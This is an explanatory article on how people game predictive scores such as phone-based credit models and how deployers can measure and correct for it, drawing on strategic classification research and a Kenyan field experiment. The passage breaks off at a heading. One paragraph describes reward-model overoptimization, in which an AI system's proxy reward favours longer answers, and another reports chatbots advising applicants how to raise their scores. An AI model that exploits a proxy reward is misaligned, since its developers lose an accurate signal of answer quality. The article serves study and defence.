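# How people and AI systems game predictive models, and how to monitor and correct for it

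## Why a published score changes what it measures

Lenders, schools, welfare agencies and online platforms use predictive models to decide whom to accept and what to offer. Such a model takes facts about a person or firm, called features, and returns a score that estimates something the institution cannot yet observe, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Once something valuable depends on the score, people have a reason to change their features. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects respond in this way. Performative prediction is the wider field, and covers any case in which deploying a model changes the data it is judged on.

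Tala, a company in Los Angeles, lends small sums to people in Kenya, the Philippines and elsewhere who have no credit history. Its app collects about 10,000 data points from an applicant's phone, and Tala decides within minutes. Its founder, Shivani Siroya, disclosed several of the signals in *A smart loan for people with no credit history (yet)* (2016), a talk with about 1.8 million views. She said that people who communicate with more than 58 contacts tend to be better borrowers, and that repayment is 6 percent higher among customers who spend most of their time in the same places. TED's *How can you trust if someone will repay a loan?* (2018) added that applicants who list over 40 percent of their contacts by first and last name are 16 times likelier to repay. That figure is hard to reconcile with Tala's overall repayment rate of more than 90 percent, since it would mean that everyone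 else repays at most one loan in sixteen. Siroya also cautioned that no single feature determines a score. Still, anyone who wanted a loan could learn several of the behaviors that Tala associates with repayment.

Tala is the deployer here, the party that uses the model to make decisions, and the applicant is the subject. The number of contacts and the share with surnames are features, the measured quantities the model takes as input. Repayment is the outcome. A subject's natural features are the values her features would have if nothing depended on them.

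An applicant who has heard about the surnames can type them in, which may raise her score but doesn't change her chance of repaying. This is gaming, which means changing a feature to get a better score without changing the outcome. Clearing a debt with another lender before she applies would instead be improvement, because it leaves her with more money to repay Tala. It should also help her score, since Tala looks at loan messages on the phone as well, as one of its executives explained in How We Made It In Africa's *How calling your mother can help you get a micro-loan in Kenya*. Her motive is the same in both cases, and neither action breaks a rule. Podimata's survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, makes the same distinction. Opening extra credit cards to raise a credit score is gaming, while studying harder to get into a school is improvement because it makes the applicant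 a better candidate.

### What a test on old data assumes

Developers usually build a score with supervised learning, which starts from past cases with recorded outcomes. Each case is a pair (x, y) of features and outcome. A program searches for the function f with the smallest average error on those pairs, and the developer then tests f on past cases the program never used. The test indicates how well f will predict outcomes for future applicants only if they come from the same distribution as the past ones, meaning that the mix of features and the chance of repayment for any given features are both unchanged.

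*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses a stylised example from school admissions to show how deploying a model breaks the correlation it relies on. The number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so a model trained on family records would give books some weight. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy many of them and leave them unread.

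In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) write the training data as pairs (x(0), y), where x(0) is behaviour under a rule that rewards nothing. After deployment the pairs become (x(f), y), because behaviour now depends on the rule f. The deployer bears the error on x(f), but the developer minimised and measured error only on x(0).

Published accuracy figures for phone-based credit scores may not hold once customers know that their phone use is scored. Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, matched call records to repayment for 7,068 subscribers whom a South American telecom had moved to postpaid plans. The fifth of subscribers with the worst scores defaulted 2.8 times as often as the fifth with the best. The records covered calls and texts from before the switch, when subscribers had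 little reason to use their phones with a credit score in mind. The ratio therefore largely reflects ordinary phone use, and it could well shrink in a product whose customers know that phone use affects their score.

In a hypothetical example, a lender has 1,000 applicants, half of whom list their contacts with surnames. Of these 500, 95 percent would repay, compared with 75 percent of the others. If the lender accepts only applicants who list surnames, it expects a default rate of 5 percent. Applicants then learn about the rule, and 300 of those who hadn't listed surnames add them. The lender now accepts 800 applicants, of whom 475 + 225 = 700 would repay, so its default rate is 12.5 percent. The rate rises because listing surnames no longer predicts repayment as well, even though no applicant has become less likely to repay.

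Gaming is a worse problem than covariate shift, in which the mix of features changes for outside reasons but the chance of the outcome, given the features, usually stays the same. A good model can still predict well under covariate shift. Under gaming, as Björkegren and colleagues point out, the rule itself changes the chance of the outcome given the features. In the invented numbers, editing a contact list is also assumed to be unrelated to repaying. If only conscientious people edited their lists, the editing would help identify good borrowers, and manipulation does improve prediction in some of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations.

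Replacing an older score is harder because the deployer's records may already contain responses to the old rule. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) treats this as a separate "brownfield" case, in which the analyst has to estimate natural behaviour instead of taking it directly from the baseline.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Social scientists were familiar with all of this in the 1970s. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a discussion of British monetary policy that any regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him. The better-known version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. It leaves out that Goodhart was describing a relation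 between two quantities. At Tala the relation is between surnames and repayment, and the pressure comes from using that relation to make lending decisions.

Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell set out in a 1979 paper on assessing planned social change, holds that the more a quantitative indicator counts in social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it was meant to track. One example is M-Shwari, a savings and loan account that the Commercial Bank of Africa and the mobile operator Safaricom launched in Kenya in 2012. CGAP's *Digital Credit* describes 2014 interviews with customers who borrowed, repaid and immediately borrowed again because they believed this would raise their loan limits. They may have been right about the algorithm, but they paid a 7.5 percent fee on every loan, and some of them had no use for the money.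 The score therefore distorted borrowing itself, whether or not it still predicted repayment. These customers changed their behavior even though the bank kept the scoring criteria secret, so a deployer that publishes nothing should not assume that its subjects won't do the same.

In 1976 Robert Lucas criticised the econometric models that governments used to compare economic policies. The relations in these models summarise how people behaved under past policies. People take policy into account when they plan, so a new policy changes the relations, and forecasts that assume they stay fixed go wrong. This can happen without anyone cheating or corrupting anything. Lucas's critique also implies a remedy, which Goodhart's remark does not. The remedy is to model the choices behind people's behaviour, then work out what they would choose under the new policy. Research on strategic classification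 does this for scores, using formal models of how people respond.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's sentence doesn't explain why a regularity collapses. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in a 2018 paper, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In each, somebody optimises a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal.

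Regressional failure follows from imperfect correlation alone. A coach who drafts basketball players purely by height, the example in *Embedded Agency*, gets a team less good than its height suggests, because height is only part of what makes a player. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, the goal plus a discrepancy. If G and ξ are independent and normal with mean zero, a standard result gives the expected goal for a candidate who measures m:

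E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

With equal variances, the candidate is on average half as good as measured. A higher measure still means a better candidate on average, and the deployer can correct for the gap by shrinking the score. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the discrepancy ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top values of M. Picking the very highest scores then does harm, even though no subject has reacted to the score.

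In extremal failure, optimisation selects cases outside the range in which the correlation held. A lender might train a model on phones with 20 to 150 contacts, find that more contacts go with better repayment, and then give its largest loans to the applicants with the most contacts. But a phone with 4,000 contacts may belong to a call centre, and the correlation may not hold there. *Embedded Agency* rates extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour can change sharply as the optimisation gets stronger.

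Causal failure arises when a proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates this with reward models, which score an AI system's answers as a stand-in for the judgement the developer cares about. Suppose that informative answers tend to be both long and good. A reward model may then score longer answers higher, and a developer who selects answers by those scores gets longer answers that are no better. Tala could unintentionally cause the same failure by having its app remind every customer to fill in missing surnames.

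Adversarial failure requires a subject who deliberately responds to the score. The parents with the attic full of books are an example, as is the applicant who types in surnames to get a loan. The other mechanisms can all mislead a lender even if its applicants have never heard of the score. In practice the mechanisms overlap, because the applicant's trick works only where a feature predicts the outcome without causing it. If the feature does cause it, the same self-interested effort improves the outcome.

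The type of error determines whether a deployer can detect it in past data. Regressional error shows up in an ordinary test on past cases. Extremal error may show up too, if those cases include extreme enough values. Adversarial failure does not appear in data collected before anyone had a reason to respond to the score, so a clean test on that data is no evidence against it.

### From the decision back to the data

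Deployers usually retrain their models. A lender, for example, trains a model on past cases and uses it to decide on new applicants. People who notice what gets rewarded adjust their behaviour. The lender records the adjusted features and whatever outcomes it gets to see, then retrains the model on those records. The new model rewards somewhat different things, so people adjust again and the cycle repeats. Whether the loop ever settles at a stable model, one that retraining leaves unchanged, depends on how strongly the data shift when the model changes.

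M-Shwari's early years followed this course fairly closely, as *How M-Shwari Works* (Cook and McKay, 2015) recounts. The bank had no borrowers to learn from at first, so it based its first scorecard on how Safaricom customers repaid small airtime advances. In the first few months, 6.1 percent of lending was non-performing at 90 days. The bank then built a second scorecard from the behaviour of M-Shwari's own customers, and Cook and McKay credit it with cutting bad loans by 2.0 percent. How much of that reduction came from the scorecard is uncertain, since people at Safaricom also credited a call-centre team that contacted borrowers about repayment. A scorecard based on M-Shwari behaviour also relies partly on loans that customers took out to score better on an earlier scorecard.

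Deployment changes data in two ways. Subjects respond to the score, which changes their features. The deployer's own decisions also change the data, and would do so even if no applicant knew that a score existed.

Some of a score's effect comes from selection. A lender observes repayment only among the people it lent to, a problem Björkegren and Grissen call "missing labels". If the model wrongly rejects market traders, for example, the lender never sees that they would have repaid, and retraining on the accepted cases repeats the mistake. The telecom in their study avoided most of this problem by extending credit permissively while it was still learning. A Tala executive told How We Made It In Africa that the company also lent to people it expected to default. M-Shwari's bank ran an experiment on customers its scorecard would have rejected. As a group they were twice as risky, but the bank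 used extra indicators to identify a subset fit to borrow, which allowed it to offer credit limits to another million customers.

Decisions based on a prediction can also change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of performative prediction, describes a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant its model rates as risky. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay and can cause the applicant to default. The default is then recorded as a correct prediction, even though the applicant might have repaid a cheaper loan in full. The reverse happens in hospitals when a model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, staff arrange extra follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The prediction is then recorded as an error.

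The two routes call for different remedies. Secrecy, or features that are hard to fake, may slow down the applicants who type in surnames, but the records will still lack traders who never got a loan. Lending to a few randomly chosen traders fills that gap but doesn't stop applicants from typing in surnames. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish both routes from shifts that would have happened without any model, such as an ageing population. All three can look to the deployer like the same fall in measured accuracy.

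## Forecasting who will change what

To forecast how subjects will respond to a new score, a deployer has to consider what the subjects want and how much money or effort each change would take. Most research on this starts from a game that Hardt and colleagues defined in 2015.

### The best response

The deployer moves first and publishes a classifier f, which returns +1 for accept and −1 for reject. Each subject sees f and picks the features x′ that maximise her benefit minus her cost:

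f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here x is her natural features, and c(x, x′) is her cost of changing them to x′. Her choice is called the best response. Being accepted rather than rejected is worth 2 on this scale, so it is easy to forecast what any one subject will do. If f already accepts her, she changes nothing. If f rejects her, she finds the features with the lowest cost among those f would accept, and adopts them if that cost is less than 2.

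Suppose a lender accepts anyone with at least 60 phone contacts, and each extra contact costs an applicant 0.1. Applicants with 41 to 59 contacts will add just enough to reach 60. Those with 40 or fewer would need at least 20 more contacts, at a cost of 2 or more, so they won't add any. All the gaming therefore comes from applicants just below the threshold, and the lender should see a cluster of applicants with exactly 60 contacts.

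In this game, the deployer uses the changed features to make decisions, and tries to match the true labels of the original features. Every response therefore counts as gaming under this model, even paying off a debt.

How hard it is for the deployer to find an accurate classifier depends on the structure of subjects' costs for changing their features. For costs they call separable, Hardt and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that can come arbitrarily close to the best accuracy any classifier could achieve against best-responding subjects. In the simplest separable case, every set of features has a cost, and a subject who moves to a more costly set pays the difference. A family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books, and getting rid of books is free. For costs in general, finding a classifier within a small margin of the best is NP-hard, so a fast method that always works probably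 doesn't exist.

Hardt and colleagues tested the algorithm on 7,076 tips about places, half of them spam, posted by users of the Brazilian social network Apontador. They used the 15 most discriminative of the data set's 60 features and set the cost of changing each one by judgement. Deleting a web address or phone number loses a spammer revenue, so they made that ten times as costly per unit as adding words. They compared the algorithm with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that takes no account of gaming. They also handicapped their own method by giving it distorted cost coefficients and leaving out part of the cost function used for the simulated spammers. It still beat the standard classifier under even a small amount of gaming. A hybrid that mixed in the standard classifier's weights often did better still, which is useful to a deployer who would rather adjust an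 existing model than replace it.

The experiment used real tips and labels, but it computed each spammer's response with a formula. It is good evidence that the method tolerates wrong guesses about costs, but it doesn't show whether real spammers choose the response that is best for them.

### Scores that pay by the point

Many scores have no single line to cross. A better score gets a borrower a larger loan or a lower rate, and every point is worth something. Let the score be β·x, where β holds the weight of each feature, and let a change cost ½(x′ − x)ᵀC(x′ − x). C is a matrix of manipulation costs. Its diagonal entries set how quickly the cost of moving each feature climbs. The other entries determine whether moving one feature makes another cheaper or dearer to move. The subject maximises

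β·x′ − ½(x′ − x)ᵀC(x′ − x)

and stops where a little more change would cost as much as it brings in, which is where β = C(x′ − x). Solving for x′ gives

x′ = x + C⁻¹β

If subjects differ in gaming ability γ, we divide each subject's cost by her γ, and the solution becomes x′ = x + γC⁻¹β.

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) use the single-feature version of this response, which is the natural value plus mβγ, where m measures how manipulable the feature is for everybody. They show that the same formula results if subjects face equal costs but differ in how much they want a good score. Gaming ability (γ) therefore covers motive, money and willingness to cheat as well as skill. Estimating C takes an experiment, such as the one Björkegren and colleagues ran in Kenya.

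The size of the change does not depend on x, so a subject at the bottom of the range changes as much as one near the top. With an accept-or-reject rule, only subjects just below the cutoff would change.

Subjects can also change a feature that has no weight in the score. Suppose a lender gives 2 points per unit of calls and nothing for airtime purchases, and both diagonal entries of C are 4. If raising one feature doesn't affect how hard it is to raise the other (off-diagonal entries of 0), subjects raise their calls by 0.5 and leave airtime alone. If raising one makes the other easier to raise, with off-diagonal entries of −2, their best response is to raise calls by 2/3 and airtime by 1/3. A lender that later adds airtime to its model would train on values that the old rule had already shifted.

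How subjects spread their effort also depends on the cost function. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) solves the accept-or-reject case for several kinds of cost. When the cost of changing each feature rises with the square of the change, a subject who needs more points changes every feature in proportion to its weight divided by its cost. When cost rises in direct proportion to the change, she puts all her effort into the one feature that earns the most points per unit of cost. A deployer who wrongly assumes squared costs may therefore forecast small changes to many features when subjects will make a very large change to one.

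### Muddled information

Suppose an applicant's score is 2x and changing x has a cost of ½·4·(change)². Each unit of change raises the score by 2, and the marginal cost is 4 times the change so far, so everyone stops at 0.5. An applicant with a natural value of 5.0 shows 5.5, and one with 4.2 shows 4.7. Because everyone shifts by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, and a deployer who knows about the shift can subtract 0.5 from each observed value to recover the natural values exactly.

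If the second applicant instead has three times the gaming ability, the same change takes her a third of the effort, so she raises her value by 1.5, from 4.2 to 5.7. She now ranks above the first applicant, and would rank above anyone with ordinary gaming ability whose natural value was less than 1 above hers. The deployer can no longer correct for gaming by subtracting a fixed amount, because an observed 5.7 may come from a natural value of 5.2 or 4.2.

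Gaming does damage because subjects differ in their ability to do it, so a shift that everyone shares does none, however large. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) extends this result to many features. Subjects distort each feature in proportion to their ability on that feature, and those abilities can be nearly equal on one feature but vary widely on another. The first feature may be safer to use even if it is easier to game.

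Frankel and Kartik call the result muddled information, because a high observed value mixes up people with high natural values and people who are good at gaming. If gaming ability is unrelated to natural values, the share of the variation in natural values that a deployer can recover with a linear estimate is

R² = Var(x) / (Var(x) + m²β²Var(γ))

The average level of γ does not appear in the formula. If everyone has the same γ, its variance is zero and R² is 1. Suppose instead that half the applicants in the example have a gaming ability of 1 and half have 3, and that natural values have a variance of 1. R² is then 0.8. If the deployer doubles the score's weight to 4x, the two groups move by 1 and 3 instead of 0.5 and 1.5, and R² falls to 0.5. The higher weight makes the feature less informative, even though nobody's gaming ability or natural value has changed.

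This does not depend on the linear formula. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows in a more general model that as incentives grow, observed behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural behaviour. It also shows that giving more observers access to the data can make it less informative to those who already use it. For instance, if landlords and employers start checking credit scores, borrowers have more reason to raise their scores, and lenders may learn less from them.

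So a deployer should expect more trouble from gaming when the stakes are high, the feature is easy to move, gaming ability varies a lot, and natural values are close together. The correlation between gaming ability and natural values also matters. Where the formula gives an R² of 0.5, a correlation of +0.5 would raise it to 0.75 and one of −0.5 would lower it to 0.25. Frankel and Kartik give a plausible example of each. Well-prepared school pupils tend to come from families that can also pay for test coaching, which makes the correlation positive. Sellers who buy fake online reviews may also be those who skimp on product quality, which would make it negative.

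### When the response itself is informative

Gaming stops being a problem for prediction when it is strongly enough correlated with the quality being predicted. The economist Michael Spence described such a case in his 1973 work on job-market signalling. If getting an education is easier for productive workers than for unproductive ones, employers can tell who is productive by who gets educated, even if the education teaches nothing useful.

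The same can happen with a loan. Two applicants might have identical phone records, though only the first would repay. The lender requires applicants to keep a small savings balance for three months. Doing so costs the first applicant 1 and the second 3, and the loan is worth 2 to each, so only the first will do it. The applicants' natural features contained no information about who would repay, so all of it comes from their response to the rule. Frankel and Kartik note that when higher types always have lower marginal costs, the deployer can identify everyone's type in equilibrium.

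A forecast can easily miss Spence's effect. In their Kenyan study, Björkegren and colleagues let manipulation costs vary with one observed characteristic and treated the remaining differences as unobserved, so, as they acknowledge, their estimates capture the effect only along that dimension. They also point out that a behaviour may predict poorly at baseline but better once the rule is in force, because it is hard to manipulate. A developer who picks features by their performance on old data could discard such a behaviour.

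Sometimes the deployer also values gaming ability itself. A pupil who is good at studying for a test may well be good at studying for later courses, which matters to a college that cares about later grades. Frankel and Kartik's conclusion reverses if the deployer puts enough weight on gaming ability, because stronger incentives then reveal more about the trait the deployer wants.

A lender that recorded applicants' features before launch can test which case applies. It can compare applicants who started with the same values and see whether those whose features changed most repay more or less often than the rest.

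### Whether people respond this way

The best-response model assumes that subjects know the weights, work out the optimal change and carry it out. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the second step in September 2024 on 100 people recruited through Prolific, an online panel, with quotas meant to represent the United States. Each participant had to advise a family member applying to a college that used an AI system to score applicants. A bar chart showed the true weight of every feature, and the weights were either similar or clearly unequal. Participants had ten hours to divide between two features, a résumé and a cover letter, or in half the conditions among four, with an interview and a LinkedIn profile added. The first four hours spent on a feature added 5 points each to it, the next four 2.5 each, and any further hours 1 each.

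With similar weights, 21 of 27 participants found an optimal split between two features, and 14 of 25 found one between four. With unequal weights, the numbers fell to 5 of 24 for two features and 1 of 24 for four. These counts somewhat exaggerate the drop, because several splits were optimal when the weights were similar, but only one was optimal for two features with unequal weights (eight hours on one and two on the other).

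With two unequally weighted features, participants spent about 5.9 hours on average on the more important one instead of the optimal 8, which is not far from an even split. With four features, they fell 4.1 hours short, and 18 of the 24 spent time on the LinkedIn profile, where any time was wasted. When the weights were similar, everyone who missed the optimum spent too much time on the résumé, which had started lower.

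People in this study therefore moved in roughly the right direction but spread their effort too evenly. The task took five minutes and paid by the hour, and participants could not learn from rejections. An applicant with a real loan at stake, or a consultant who prepares hundreds of applications, would probably get closer to the optimum. But participants had a complete and truthful account of the rule, which few real applicants have.

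Ebrahimi and colleagues show that clumsy gaming can help or hurt the deployer. A subject who misjudges the model's weights may stop short of the decision threshold or overshoot it. If those who stop short are mostly qualified and those who cross it are mostly unqualified, the deployer does worse than it would against subjects who judged the weights correctly. In one of their numerical examples, this happens even though the deployer knows about the bias and has chosen its classifier to account for it.

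*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rational subject with one taken from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of decisions under risk. These subjects count losses more heavily than gains, judge their chances against a rough personal reference point, and overrate small probabilities. A classifier designed for rational subjects may then be too strict, because it raises its threshold against gaming that doesn't happen and turns away qualified people. It may also be too lenient, because some subjects change their features more than a rational person would.

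On six data sets, a classifier trained to expect rational responses lost between 5.5 and 8.4 percentage points of accuracy when the simulated subjects had these biases. On credit data, its accuracy fell from 76.1 to 69.5 percent. A classifier that Lv and colleagues trained for biased subjects reached 82.4 percent on the same data, and was 9 to 13 points more accurate than the first across the six sets. But they simulated the biased responses with the same kind of psychological mechanisms that their classifier allows for, so the results estimate how much a wrong behavioural assumption might reduce accuracy and are not evidence that borrowers behave like this.

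The linear formula helps show which biases matter. Lv and colleagues' default setting counts losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. If subjects in the earlier example weigh their costs this way and are otherwise rational, they move by 0.22 instead of 0.5. If they all do so, the ranking stays intact, and a deployer who subtracts 0.5 is too strict with everybody by the same amount, which can be fixed after some real responses come in. If people differ in how much they dislike the effort, or in which features they think count, the bias acts like unequal gaming ability, and the deployer loses information that no uniform correction can restore. The Prolific study suggests that people do differ. With two features of unequal importance, 3 of the 24 participants put all ten hours into one, while most of the others gave the more important feature too little time.

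### Applicants who ask a language model

Someone who finds the arithmetic hard can now ask a chatbot. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings and asked three OpenAI models how each person should divide their effort. The models got a description of the task and the person's profile, but not the scoring rule. Xie and colleagues compared the advice with the theoretical best response, computed from the rule. The average rise in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was as follows.

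| Setting | Best response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the theory reasonably approximates the behavior of people who follow such advice. That seems right for law school and public assistance, and roughly right for hiring. It does not hold for loans, where the best of the three models achieved about a tenth of the theoretical gain.

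The effort figures suggest that this is because GPT-5 recommended changes the loan rule barely rewarded. It sensibly advised people to cut their debt ratio, use less of their available credit and raise their income. The best response put most of its effort into increasing the number of real-estate loans, which the fitted rule happened to reward. Generic advice seems to come close to the best response when a rule rewards common-sense changes, but to miss it when the rule rewards something else because of a quirk in the model. An adviser who had seen the rule might well have noticed that it rewarded real-estate loans.

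The best response stops where the burden of more effort would exceed its benefit. The language models sometimes recommended effort beyond that point, so a higher score than the best response, as with GPT-5 in hiring, does not mean better advice.

The advice also varied from person to person, whereas the theoretical response to these rules was the same for everyone. By the logic of muddled information, this variation could do more harm than the average shift. However, no one followed the advice, and GPT-5, the newest of the three models, dates from August 2025. Instead of relying on these results, deployers can describe their own application process to the chatbots that applicants use, enter made-up profiles, and see which features the advice would change.

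### Subjects who act together

A subject acting alone can change her own score but rarely the rule. A group can sometimes change the rule or its output, which researchers call algorithmic collective action. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite Uber drivers who coordinated when they logged on and off the app to influence surge pricing.

The share of drivers who must take part depends on what the algorithm reacts to. Suppose a district has 40 drivers and 50 ride requests, and prices rise once there are 1.5 requests per driver. Seven drivers, or about 18 percent, would have to log off. All the drivers then get the higher price, including those who stayed online throughout, so each would rather someone else logged off.

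With a model that retrains on its own records, a much smaller group may be enough. Imagine that some reliable borrowers agree to add an odd but harmless marker to their phones, such as a contact with a particular name. They all repay. When the lender retrains, the model finds that people with the marker repay and starts to accept others who have it. Let s be the group's share of all records, p the share of other borrowers who have the marker by chance, and q the repayment rate among those. The repayment rate that the lender observes for the marker is

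(s + (1 − s)pq) / (s + (1 − s)p)

If the lender accepts anyone whose predicted repayment is at least 90 percent, and q is 70 percent, this works once s/(1 − s) reaches 2p. The rarer the marker is among other borrowers, the smaller the share of records the group needs. That share is about 0.2 percent if one in a thousand other borrowers has the marker by chance, and about 17 percent if a tenth do.

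These numbers apply to an idealised lender that estimates a separate repayment rate for applicants with the marker. Developers often build models to disregard rare patterns, and the group would have to be larger to influence such a model. The group's members must also be people the lender already accepts, because otherwise it never sees them repay. Once outsiders who don't repay copy the marker, the next retraining will reduce its value.

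Groups could also agree to game less. Suppose a lender has a fixed number of loans to give out, and all applicants have equal gaming ability and behave as in the example with the score of 2x. Each applicant spends 0.5 to raise her value by 0.5, and the ranking stays the same, so they would all be better off if nobody gamed. But almost everyone has to keep to such an agreement for it to work, because a single applicant who breaks it overtakes all those whose natural values are less than 0.5 above her own.

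## Measuring manipulation costs and fitting a rule that allows for them

A deployer can use the formula x′ = x + γC⁻¹β to predict how people will respond only if they know C, the matrix of manipulation costs, and how much gaming ability γ varies between people. Records of past behaviour don't include either. Björkegren and colleagues measured both in Nairobi in 2019, fitted a scoring rule that allowed for them, and then paid people according to either that rule or a standard one. They know of no earlier trial of such a rule on people who had a reason to game it.

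The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to enrol 1,557 smartphone owners. They installed an app that imitated those of phone-based lenders and recorded more than 1,000 measures of how each person used the phone. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so the app instead predicted traits they already knew, mostly from a survey, such as monthly income or an above-median score on Raven's matrices, a non-verbal intelligence test. Participants earned more that week if the prediction was higher, up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10).

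### Paying for one behaviour at a time

Each participant began with a control week, in which she received the same sum however she used her phone. In each later week of this phase, about a third of participants had another control week. The estimate of a participant's natural features is her average behaviour in her control weeks, adjusted for anything that affected everyone's phone use at the time.

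In the other weeks the app offered her money for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text she sent after 6 p.m. A random draw decided the behaviour and the amount. Some draws were penalties, which took money off a base payment each time she called or texted. Because the offers were random, any systematic difference between paid and control weeks is a response to the money.

The researchers did not have the budget to test all 1,000 measures. They picked behaviours that predicted one of the traits in control weeks, and added close substitutes that they expected to be easier or harder to change. For example, if outgoing calls looked predictive, they tested incoming calls too. Testing substitutes meant they could learn what to use in place of features that were easy to game.

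Under the formula, a behaviour shifts by γ times the incentive divided by the cost. If an offer of 1 cent per call leads a person of ordinary gaming ability (γ = 1) to make two more calls a week, the cost of calls is 0.5. The full method estimates all the costs together, by searching for the C that comes closest to satisfying this condition for every pair of behaviours j and k:

average of βₖ · [x′ⱼ − xⱼ − γ(C⁻¹β)ⱼ] = 0

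The term in brackets is the part of the change in behaviour j that the model doesn't explain. If C is right, this part should be unrelated to the incentive on behaviour k, because that incentive was assigned at random.

The researchers tested whether paying people for one behaviour also changed another. Paying for missed incoming calls, for instance, also raised the number of texts people sent, perhaps because they were asking friends to ring them. But 94.5 percent of these cross-effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the researchers set all the cross-effects to zero and kept only one cost per behaviour. Here are some of the final estimates from Björkegren and colleagues' August 2026 appendix, with the weekly response each implies for a person of ordinary gaming ability.

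| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Extra per week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Text sent or received, 6–10 p.m. | 0.057 | 18 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different person who texts you | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Second of average evening call length | 19,761 | almost none |

Calls are harder to change than texts, and incoming calls are harder to change than outgoing ones. Incoming texts are only slightly harder to change than outgoing ones, presumably because people can ask a friend to text them. Averages and measures of variability tend to be much harder to change than simple counts.

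The highest of the 64 costs, 184 billion, is for the share of time a person spends within half a kilometre of the Busara office. A figure that large means the experiment detected no response, and it can't be read as a price, because the estimation method pushes weak responses towards zero (and hence costs towards infinity) to reduce noise. Costs also can't be compared directly across features measured in different units, such as texts, seconds and percentage points. A deployer who repeats the exercise should be wary of a feature that looks impossible to game after a week of small payments, because the fitted rule will rely on it.

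People varied a good deal in their ability to game a model. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9 percent easier to change their behaviour, but most of the variation was not explained by such differences. With the unexplained variation included, a person at the 90th percentile of ability found manipulation twice as easy as one at the 10th. People differed most in how easily they could change the behaviours that were easiest to change on average, roughly in proportion, so these behaviours add the most noise to a score.

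The random incentives also made it possible to check the assumption that cost rises with the square of the change. If it does, people's responses should be linear in the size of the incentive. They were approximately linear, though people reacted less to penalties than to rewards.

### Fitting the weights

The robust estimator chooses an intercept α and weights β to minimise

average of [y − α − β·(x + γC⁻¹β)]² + λ·Σ|βₖ|

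This formula replaces the x of an ordinary regression with x + γC⁻¹β. The weights therefore appear twice, once to turn behaviour into a prediction and once to determine how people will change their behaviour. A deployer can't observe a new applicant's gaming ability, γ, so the fitting procedure draws ten values of γ for each person in the training data from its estimated distribution and averages the error over them. The last term penalises the total size of the weights. The researchers set this penalty so that no rule would use more than three features, which kept the rules short enough to explain on a small phone screen.

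The same penalty without the response term gives LASSO, a standard method for choosing a few features out of many, which Björkegren and colleagues used for comparison. LASSO can discard the feature that is hard to game. In one of their simulations, the outcome depends on two unrelated features with true weights of 1.4 and 1, and the feature with the larger weight has one-eighth the manipulation cost of the other. For unrelated features of equal spread, LASSO takes the same amount off both weights as the penalty grows. Once it has taken 1 off each, the hard-to-game feature is gone and the easy one still has a weight of 0.4. The robust estimator instead moves weight towards the hard-to-game feature as manipulation gets easier. It is therefore risky to pick features with LASSO before looking into gaming, because LASSO may already have dropped the best replacement for a feature that is easy to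 game.

For income, the standard rule paid 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule lowered the payment for calls only to 0.542 cents, but cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.107 cents. It dropped texts received and instead deducted 0.121 cents for each evening text, which costs somewhat more to manipulate. Based on the estimated costs, an ordinary participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week in response to the standard rule's deduction for texts sent, and 3 fewer in response to the robust rule's.

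The estimator doesn't always shrink the weight on an easily changed feature by much. In another simulation in the appendix, ordinary least squares gives such a feature a weight of 1.96 regardless of who finds it easy to game. The robust weight is 1.88 if people with high outcomes find the feature easier to game, since gaming then helps to identify them, but 0.31 if they find it harder. In Kenya, the estimator could account for a link between outcomes and ease of gaming only through self-reported technical skills.

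### Why the best weights look wrong on the data

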